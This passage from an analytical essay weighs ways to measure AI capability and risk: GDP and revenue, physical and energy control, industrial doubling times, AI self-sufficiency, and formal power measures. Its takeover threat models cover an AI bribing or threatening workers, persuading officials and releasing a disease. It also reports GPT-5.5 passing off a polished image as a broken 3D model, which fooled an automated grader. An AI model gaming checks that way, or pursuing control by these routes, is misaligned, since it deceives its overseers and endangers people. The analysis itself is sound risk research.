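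Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend, and growth did not take off until about 1850. A commenter objected that growth was already extraordinary by 1700, because Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo replied that much of the conquest was over by the time an observer could have been sure of the change. He agreed that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output, and that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought.

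Another objection is that every measure is imperfect and GDP is at least concrete. Kokotajlo replies that it is better to define the right thing imprecisely than the wrong thing precisely. A further objection is that there are far more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so economic growth should speed up first. He answers that faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks, and by then those tasks could easily include the ones needed for at least one route to disaster.

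Christiano also objected that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a system widely before anyone built a substantially better one. Kokotajlo reports this objection in a later review of his own essay, posted under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He found it helpful but did not change his position.

Some recent evidence favours Christiano. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI had mostly improved broadly and continuously, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. If dangerous skills improve in the same way, weaker, saleable versions should appear first. But the tasks came from a catalogue of ordinary jobs, few of which involve competing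 for political control.

The argument counts against GDP more than against economic measures in general. Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better measure, since investors can respond to a product years before it shows up in national output.

### How GDP statistics can miss a technical revolution

Even if companies adopted AI immediately, GDP might not rise much, because of how statisticians add up different goods. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, gives an example with apples and brass. In the first year, people produce 3 units of each, and every unit costs $1. Then someone finds a far better way of making brass, so its price falls to 10 cents per unit and production rises to 15 units, while the price and output of apples stay the same.

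At the old prices, output grows from $6 to $18, a factor of 3. At the new prices, the same quantities give growth from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of 1.36, because the extra brass is worth very little. Wentworth concludes that long-run growth figures mostly track the goods that technology has changed least. After a huge jump in AI, housing or old paintings might make up most of measured output.

Since 1996, US statisticians have combined the prices of neighbouring periods and linked the results in a chain, instead of using one fixed set of prices. Their formula would put growth in this example at about 2.02. Chaining makes the figures less sensitive to the choice of year, but a good that becomes very cheap still loses weight over time if people spend a smaller share of their money on it.

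The economist Philip Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the growth rate g as an average weighted by spending:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ,

where gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i and σᵢ is its share of spending. If AI services take 5% of spending and double in a year while everything else grows by 2%, total growth is 6.9%. If their price falls so fast that they take only 1% of spending, the same doubling gives total growth of about 3%.

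New goods can lower measured growth even while they make people better off. In one of Trammell's examples, food production grows by 5% a year until someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1%. People gradually shift their spending to music, and measured growth falls towards 1%, though they have as much food as they would have had without the quartets. Trammell thinks AI will probably automate everything eventually, but he gives about an even chance that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate, either because something in fixed supply limits it or because new goods like these hold it down. A world could therefore automate nearly all its work without passing Cotra's mark in the statistics.

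Some economists answer that the falling weight is correct. In the discussion of *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, one commenter pointed out that a transistor in 1960 helped to plan moon missions, while an extra one today may only sharpen a video. Another showed that real GDP is a sound measure of small changes over short periods. It is less reliable for large, sudden changes. If a pill that added 30 healthy years to life began as a luxury and slowly became cheap, GDP would rise as sales grew. If the pill were almost free from the first day, it would add little to GDP and could ruin much of the healthcare industry, so GDP might fall. The commenter who proposed this example concluded that growth figures have the assumption of a slow takeoff built in.

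### A bottleneck in numbers

GDP can also stay low because AI really does not raise output much. This happens when work needs two inputs that cannot easily replace each other. Let C be cognitive input, such as planning and design, and P physical input, such as machines and manual labour. Suppose that

output = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P).

With both inputs at 1, output is 1. Now let AI multiply C by ten every year while P stays at 1.

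| Year | C | Output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 10 | 1.82 | 82% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.998 | 1% |

Output can't exceed 2 however large C gets, because the term 0.5/P stays at 0.5. Someone who watched only output would see one year of very fast growth and then a return to normal, although cognitive input was still growing tenfold each year. From year 1 levels, doubling C would add about 5% to output, while doubling P would add 83%.

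Economists call the slow inputs weak links. Jones and Tonetti built a growth model on this idea and calibrated it to historical data. In their model, automation makes growth accelerate, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks people still perform limit output even after machines have taken over most of the others. Regulation can also limit growth. The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers a future in which very strong AI systems exist but hardly anyone gets richer, because governments keep AI from changing housing or medicine.

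A bottleneck in total output would not necessarily prevent a takeover. Persuading a few hundred officials takes a lot of C and hardly any P, so a system at C = 1,000 might be very good at it even if the economy had stopped growing. A plan that depended on factories or an army would still be limited by the shortage of P. The ceiling on output also holds only while P is fixed, and AI that could build and run machines would raise it.

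### Revenue and jobs in late 2026

AI companies' sales have grown fast. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

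The labour market has changed far less. US unemployment stood at 4.0% in November, when payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is roughly 0.1% of the US labour force. The bank also estimated that data-centre construction employed 319,000 more people than it would have if the earlier trend had continued.

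Revenue is the best evidence of capability among these figures, because few customers keep paying for a useless tool. But it also depends on price, marketing and the supply of chips. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Epoch tested GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra in those two months, so OpenAI's models were improving even though its revenue was nearly flat.

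Revenue also understates how much people gain from AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gave US consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid for it. It also reports that almost 53% of the population had adopted the technology within three years, a faster spread than that of the personal computer or the internet. On Davidson's scale, 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $0.5 trillion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined sales were running at about $118 billion a year, equivalent to about a quarter of 1% of cognitive tasks. Since Davidson's scale counts what AI *could* readily automate, sales give only a rough lower bound.

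The number of layoffs attributed to AI is weak evidence of capability, because employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway and the count omits jobs that companies never filled. It is better evidence of adoption, since it roughly shows where managers are acting on their beliefs about what AI can do. The unemployment rate is an even less direct measure of capability. A rate of 4.0% makes it unlikely that AI has already replaced a large part of the workforce, but it is equally consistent with weak AI, strong AI that few firms have learned to use, and AI that creates about as much work as it removes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, provides some evidence for the last possibility among freelancers. It found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

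### The case for economic measures

Despite these problems, economic measures have strengths that no benchmark matches. A company's sales reflect thousands of kinds of task, done in disorderly real workplaces and weighted by what each is worth to customers. Sales figures therefore already include the realism that the tests of paid work described above had to add piece by piece.

Sales are also hard to game. In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A grader could catch this only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety found that its automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human judges' figure. A client who needed the 3D model would soon discover the flaw. Companies can still make their revenue look larger.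 Reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, but that figure counted sales through partners in full, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026).

High economic output is strong evidence that a system can do the work, but low output is weak evidence that it cannot. The reverse is nearly true of task scores, so low task scores are more reassuring than low economic output. Economic figures also come late, and sales figures provide no direct evidence about a model that a company keeps for its own research.

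The two hypothetical systems illustrate both difficulties. System A has perfect examination results but is connected to nothing, so it has no customers and an economic output of zero. System B runs payments, logistics and factories and handles a large part of a region's trade, but most of the value of that trade comes from the trucks, the warehouses and the people who work there. To measure B's own contribution, its operators would have to run the network without it for a while. If they could not, their dependence on B would matter more to an argument about risk than its sales.

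## Control over physical technology

An AI system can have physical control, meaning command of machines, energy supplies, factories and laboratories, in three grades:

- Design: the system works out how to make a drug, a weapon or a power plant, and people decide whether to make it.
- Direction: the system gets people to build and run things by telling them what to do.
- Independent construction: the system builds machines and keeps them working without human labour.

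### The argument from human history

Humans have had roughly their present brains for 100,000 years or more, and for most of that time they lived in small bands. They came to dominate other species by accumulating tools, crops and machines over many generations. Their power grew fastest after the industrial revolution began, much too quickly for evolution to have made them more intelligent. If human dominance rests on technology, an AI system is dangerous to the extent that it can build and run technology, and the skills that tests measure matter only as far as they help it do that.

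Intelligence still matters under this argument, since chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate technology and have accumulated very little. But the argument suggests that mental ability can exist for a long time before it has large physical effects. An AI system might have such effects much sooner, because the technology already exists and people have written down a good deal of how it works.

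Superior intelligence may not be necessary either. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. Benchmark scores don't measure how many copies of a system exist or what resources they control.

### Whether an AI system needs its own hands

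The usual reply is that an AI system can get people to do physical work by hiring, persuading or tricking them, much as heads of state rely on others to mine ore and assemble tanks. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, summarising Kokotajlo's views, describes a possible stage in which superintelligent systems coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss a similar arrangement, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace the people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

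An AI system that directs human workers has less secure control than one that can build things without them, because workers can refuse, strike or warn others. Its control is less secure the more workers it needs. It might bribe or threaten a few hundred people, but it could hardly do the same to ten million without anyone noticing.

The physical control an AI system would need also depends on the kind of catastrophe. Releasing an engineered disease might take a design and a few people in one laboratory with the skill to follow it. Holding political control would take direction on a large scale. Only a system that meant to kill everyone and survive would need independent construction, because its power supply would fail soon after the people who maintained it died.

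### Energy commanded

One way to put a number on physical control is to count energy. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the power they use, and Carl Sagan later turned the ranking into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts. A civilisation using 10¹⁶ watts has K = 1. One using 10²⁶ watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, has K = 2. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is 13.3, so K is about 0.73.

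AI data centres draw tens of gigawatts. At 30 gigawatts, or 3 × 10¹⁰ watts, K is about 0.45. If the true figure were twice as high, K would rise by only 0.03. Because the scale is logarithmic, 0.45 looks fairly close to humanity's 0.73, although 30 gigawatts is only about 0.15% of the power humanity uses.

An AI system can use a lot of electricity while controlling very little of it. A utility decides whether to supply a data centre and a company decides what runs there, and the AI model on the chips has no control over either decision. Conversely, a program that scheduled a national electricity grid might run on a single server and direct 50 gigawatts. A measure of control would count the electrical power that a system could redirect and that people could not take back. That amount is close to zero for the models in today's data centres.

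### How fast an industrial base could double

If a thousand robots could make more robots and everything robots need, they would become a million after ten doublings. The doubling time therefore indicates how long people would have to respond. It also indicates how soon energy use could grow. Going from K = 0.73 to K = 1 requires a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. That would take about nine years if energy use doubled annually, but about two centuries if it doubled every 23 years, as the world economy does now.

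*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that an economy in which AI and robots do all the work could double in size about once a year. Binder started with US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each one holds. He then replaced the workers with robots and computer chips and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow by reinvesting its output. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and partly because new factories would have nobody to staff them.

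The result changes with the assumptions, as Binder's article and the longer series behind it show:

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods, all output reinvested | about 1 year |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | close to 2 years |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, factories keep present hours | just over 2 years |
| Production redesigned with existing or past methods | 4 to 8 months |

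*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives the fastest estimate. The estimate excludes offices, driver's cabs and other things that only human workers need, and assumes a return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery, since labour would be cheap again.

The main case in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. Working around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. The main case also assumes that matching a human brain takes a million billion calculations a second. The plausible range for that number spans four orders of magnitude, but the pessimistic case above raises it only tenfold. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, though he expects those costs to fall quickly.

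Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. In a simplified economy with one kind of capital,

g = a·e^(−gτ),

where g is the growth rate, a is the amount of new capital that each unit of capital produces in a year, and τ is the delay before new capital starts work. With a at 0.8 and no delay, the economy doubles in about 10 months. A one-year delay lengthens this to 17 months and a two-year delay to 22. Making capital twice as productive then helps less than one might expect, because with a two-year delay the doubling time falls only from 22 months to 15.

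These figures are for an economy that has already reorganized itself to grow. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Readers of the first part objected that advanced chips could slow growth because their production is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that producers could make up for long delays by building more capacity. He also said he had not studied the bottleneck in detail.

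*The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the number doubled every year at first, it would be doubling every six months after one to five years. A reader objected that solar panels take time to generate as much energy as was used to make them. If that takes a year, a factory that put all its solar energy into making more panels would still need at least about eight months to double its supply.

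A deeper disagreement is about work that machines cannot do, which forms the weak links that hold back output in Jones and Tonetti's model. Binder answers that if people had to do only one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of people. That works if the workers can move to where the task is, but Lee points out that many such tasks are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of a job, someone has to be at that mine.

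Binder's calculation helps answer people who think that raw materials or factory-building would rule out fast growth even with full automation. It is not evidence that full automation is near. He says that economists who forecast slow growth may be right, but that they are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen.

### Whether AI could keep itself running

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a more direct test in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to repair power lines and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. When a material ran short, they would have to find a substitute.

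The test depends on what equipment people have installed as well as on what AI can do. If humans still maintained the power stations, an AI with all the necessary knowledge might shut down for lack of robots to do that work. Cotra thinks the dependence on installed equipment is an advantage of the test, because she expects companies to automate chip and energy production soon after they can.

She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

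Cotra and Lee disagree largely because they see different problems with today's robots. Cotra suspects that control software limits the robots more than their bodies do, in which case better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. Lee emphasises touch, battery life and repair. He also mentions Starship's delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier but still are not everywhere.

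Repair matters because it helps determine how long robots last, and therefore how many a factory can sustain. A factory that makes 50,000 robots a year can sustain a population of 500,000 if each robot lasts ten years, but fewer than 1,000 if each has to be replaced after a week.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that work because automating it would be profitable. If they don't, she thinks AI could learn it by reading and experimenting.

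Cotra would rather track how many people AI still needs than use a yes-or-no test, which gives little warning. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions. She considers the difference between a million and a thousand very important, because with only a thousand needed, a small group of coerced or willing people could make up for what the robots lacked. Lee doubts that the number will fall that far soon. He thinks tens of millions of people would have to do the physical work even if an AI made all the high-level decisions.

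Another post in Planned Obsolescence measures the same progress by how much output would disappear if people stopped working. Today every major sector would lose 100% of its output, because machines such as combine harvesters still need people to run them. Cotra calls the point at which machines could first produce anything alone "adequacy". At "parity", removing the machines and AI would do more damage than removing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would raise output. She thinks AI could easily take over the world by the time it reached supremacy in making chips, energy and everything else it runs on. Adequacy would be much harder to notice, because nobody would hand over a whole industry to machines that could barely run it.

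### What robots could do in 2026

Robots were still a long way from maintaining an industrial economy in 2026. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI task by task. Robots already delivered food and moved goods around warehouses, where, according to roboticists, they also picked up items of varying weight and fragility with over 99% reliability. Most other handling and assembly remained in the laboratory. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC case, a reasonable proxy for some data-centre maintenance. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but that matters less if they can work 20 hours a day.

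Rivière and Denain identified the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining. Robots have improved at this since their February report. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador 2026) describes a test in which the robot maker Figure put its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. This large gain came from training alone, which supports Cotra's view of the bottleneck. However, the robots still failed in 44% of trials of household chores, so they are not ready to repair a transformer.

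The best team on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 simulated household activities, completed 12.4% of its tasks in full, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. The headline figure therefore does not come from robots working in real homes.

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a small base. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 robots in the first half of 2026 and forecast over 50,000 for the full year. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Industrial orders are often tentative. For example, the logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000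 humanoid robots* (2026).

Shipments alone are a poor measure of physical control, because a robot used for trade fair demonstrations counts as much as one that repairs machinery. They also leave out fixed arms, driverless vehicles and other specialised machines, which do most of the automated work. For an argument about risk, it would be more useful to know which jobs in chip factories and power stations still need a person.

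### Systems A and B, and a machine nobody builds

System A, which beats every expert in examinations but has no tools, may be excellent at design. However, it cannot build anything, and it can direct only the people who read its answers. It could use a lot of energy if it runs on many chips, but it does not control that energy.

System B runs factories and logistics, so it directs machines and warehouse staff across a region. But people repair its trucks and supply its electricity, and if they all stopped working, deliveries would soon stop too. B has far more physical control than A, but it is no closer to self-sufficiency unless it can replace those people. Its control is also insecure as long as its operators can take the machines back.

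A third system, C, designs a new kind of reactor that nobody builds. The design doesn't increase the energy C controls, and nobody can be sure the reactor works until someone builds it. C could still be dangerous if its next design were for a disease. Building a reactor takes thousands of workers and a great deal of money, so many people have a chance to refuse, whereas producing and using a disease might take only one laboratory and a few willing people.

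## Power over outcomes: formal definitions

An AI system might change the world through money, persuasion or the law as well as by building and running machines, so a measure of power over outcomes has to cover all of these. Researchers have proposed several formal measures, which can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, mainly because some measure a system's skill and others its situation.

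The word "intelligence" tends to obscure this difference. In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), Magnus Vinding distinguishes cognitive abilities from the ability to achieve goals. He was responding to the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. If "intelligence" means cognitive abilities, Vinding thinks the claim is too simple, because a competent head without arms or legs could not escape from a lion. Humans also have hands, speech and the tools that earlier generations left them. The claim is almost true by definition if "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals.

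Vinding was answering people who held that cognitive ability is what lets an animal make the most of tools. He accepts that the brain is necessary, but considers it insufficient for nearly everything people do. He also doubts that John von Neumann, a mathematical genius, would have been a good choice to lead a world takeover. An argument switches from one sense of "intelligence" to another when its evidence is about cognitive ability and its conclusion is about achieving goals.

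### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's verbal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, seems to use Vinding's second sense. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and selects its next action.
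- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward that might come next. The rewards stand for the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
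- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit of complexity, which favours agents that look for simple explanations first. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits, and chess was the most complex. A perfect chess program that earned nothing elsewhere would score 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A simple learner that earned half the reward in the two easier environments and nothing at chess would score 0.1875, almost 200 times as much. Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score for this reason.

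Legg and Hutter give little weight to success in one actual situation. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who answers yes gets the note in the first twelve rounds, but is shot in round 13. Legg and Hutter say that yes is still the intelligent answer in that round, although someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

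The formula also leaves out the agent's body. If a robot loses its legs, its rule for choosing actions stays the same and only the environment it faces changes. Its universal intelligence is therefore unchanged, even though it can now achieve fewer of its goals. The verbal definition describes an ability to achieve goals, but the formula measures something much closer to cognitive ability.

The real world hardly affects the score either. If describing it takes at least 1,000 bits, its weight is below 10^(−300), and taking over the planet would add almost nothing to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter say that a very high score implies reasonably good performance in many complex environments. But such a score doesn't establish whether the agent would prevail over people from its actual starting position.

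Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by testing an agent in a random sample of simulated environments. The ranking of two agents can depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, though Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, starts from results. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he defines a quantity that amounts to

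optimization power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached),

where the agent's own preferences decide what is good. If there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and the agent reaches the one it likes best, it has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. Reaching one of its favourite 16 takes 6 bits, and reaching the better half takes 1. Each extra bit means hitting a target half the size.

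To use this measure, an observer has to know what the agent wants. Any particular series of 30 coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so it would count as 30 bits if someone had wanted exactly that series. Yudkowsky therefore requires a guess about an agent's preferences to improve predictions by more bits than it takes to state the guess.

The observer also has to decide how to count outcomes. Suppose the observer describes the best of the 1,024 outcomes in more detail, dividing it into 512 equally good variants. There are now 1,535 outcomes, 512 of them tied for best, and the same achievement falls from 10 bits to about 1.6. In the physical world, no single way of counting is obviously correct.

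A commenter objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimization power. He reserves "intelligence" for optimization that works across many domains and uses resources efficiently. Raw optimization power thus measures the achievement of goals by any means, and the efficiency condition is meant to tie the definition of intelligence more closely to cognitive ability.

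### What a good definition should do

Two days later Yudkowsky listed eight criteria for a definition of intelligence, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008):

- It should separate function from form. The Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, fails here. Anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, but knowing that does not help anyone to build an aeroplane.
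- It should give a quantity instead of a yes or no.
- It should not be specific to humans. Giving machines an IQ test would be like judging aircraft by a test designed for pigeons.
- It should allow comparisons between agents that want different things. Average utility does not, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 5 changes the average without changing its preferences.
- It should let an observer recognise intelligence from behaviour, without assuming in advance what the agent wants.
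- It should give credit for creative shortcuts. In real life, an agent might win at chess by plucking the opponent's queen off the board.
- Ideally it would provide a practical test. Yudkowsky gives this one up, because it conflicts with comparing different goals and with crediting shortcuts.
- It should rate very highly an entity that can build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's output. It should not do so for one that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it wanted to and had hands.

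The last criterion mixes Vinding's two senses. In the wagon example, Yudkowsky supplies the hands, so only cognitive ability is in doubt. He does not say what the builder of the Dyson sphere starts with, though it would need enormous amounts of material and energy. An entity sealed in a vault could not build one, even if it had all the necessary knowledge. If it still deserves a high rating, the criterion is about what it could do given tools, and a high rating is no evidence that it could get out of the vault.

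### Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord replied with two tasks. In the first, a program has to output 10 million bits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so the share of successful outcomes is 2 in 2^10,000,000 and the task scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the 10 million bits have to form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so this task scores fewer bits, even though it is much harder than the first, which takes only a few lines of code.

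Yudkowsky answered that the first task, finding the string, looks easy because a person sees the solution at once and can imagine a short program for it. A searcher that tried strings at random, and learned only whether each one passed, would find the string harder than the song. He concluded that optimization power cannot be the same as how impressive a solution is to humans, and that impressiveness should have a more complicated definition that builds on optimization power. Another commenter pointed out that if the searcher learned how close each attempt was, the string would again be much easier than the song.

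This defends the definition only as a measure, in bits, of how rare an outcome is, and a rare outcome may be neither difficult nor important. Yudkowsky himself imagines a single switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting that switch takes one bit, while printing 10 million zeros takes 9,999,999. Arguments about catastrophe concern switches like that one, so ranking AI systems by total bits could be badly misleading.

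### Hanson's production function

Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used to achieve it. The economist Robin Hanson thought this made little sense and proposed using a production function, which relates a system's output on a task to its inputs and features. The earlier formula for output from cognitive and physical input is a simple example. Unlike a single ratio of output to resources, it shows how much each input adds.

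Yudkowsky agreed that division was crude. He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve the same number of bits per calculation, but the second is probably much better designed. Comparing the two minds with random guessing supports his view. Guessing would take about 1.1 trillion attempts to find a 40-bit outcome, so the first mind may be doing little better than chance. Finding an 80-bit outcome would take about 600 billion times as many guesses as the second mind's two trillion calculations.

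Yudkowsky still had several objections to production functions. Economists usually add up different inputs and outputs at market prices, but prices reflect people's judgement, and a society of foolish investors would get them wrong. Information is hard to count as an input or an output, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If a mind would rather have two more processors than one more unit of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is less useful or the mind is bad at using it. He admitted that he might have to settle for ranking minds with the same resources, without giving any of them a number.

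Even if these objections are correct, Hanson's approach has an advantage for arguments about risk because it treats skill and resources as separate inputs. One can therefore ask what a system of fixed skill would achieve with more money or machines. Answering that would require observing the system, or similar ones, with different amounts of money and machines.

### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure of how many options an agent has. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what it later perceives:

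empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′).

Here s is the present state, A is the agent's sequence of actions and S′ is the later state. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits that knowing the actions would reveal about the later state. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing the actions.

When every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach four states has 2 bits of empowerment. The same agent has 0 bits in a locked room where nothing it does makes a perceptible difference, although it is as skilful as before. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures potential influence, whether or not the agent uses it. They say the formula would apply in the same way to money in a bank account, status in a group of chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

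Because empowerment is a maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions, it does not depend on the agent's skill. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chose at random, its actions would carry only about 0.08 bits of information about the outcome, because it would seldom pick the one that differs. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could divide its choices equally between the two effects. An agent that never discovered the differing action would also have an empowerment of 1 bit.

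Measuring power over outcomes also requires choosing which parts of the future count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select the features the agent seeks to control. A poor choice can make the result meaningless, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In their example, a person has three moves and might have any of four goals. A robot assistant can either give the person a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals or let the person pursue the goals directly.

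With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each move, which allows 8³ = 512 histories and gives 9 bits. Without it, they can reach one of the four goals at one of the three moves, or reach none, which allows 13 histories and gives 3.70 bits. Empowerment is higher with the board, even though the person can't reach any of the goals with it.

### Turner's measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state, and average over many such functions:

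POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most reward that any course of action could earn under R, starting from state s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

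Suppose that an agent can move to any of n states and stay there, and that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the state with the highest reward. The largest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average, so the agent's POWER is n/(n + 1).

| States within reach | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 |

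An agent with no choice at all still scores 0.50, because a randomly chosen goal is half satisfied by whatever happens.

Turner and colleagues give cases where their measure, POWER, works better than standard empowerment. In one, an agent can reach equally many states at every future time from either of two starting points, but only one lets it choose the intermediate and final states independently. Empowerment is the same for both starting points, while POWER is higher for the one that allows this choice. They accept that a version of empowerment based on whole histories might solve this, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use such a version.

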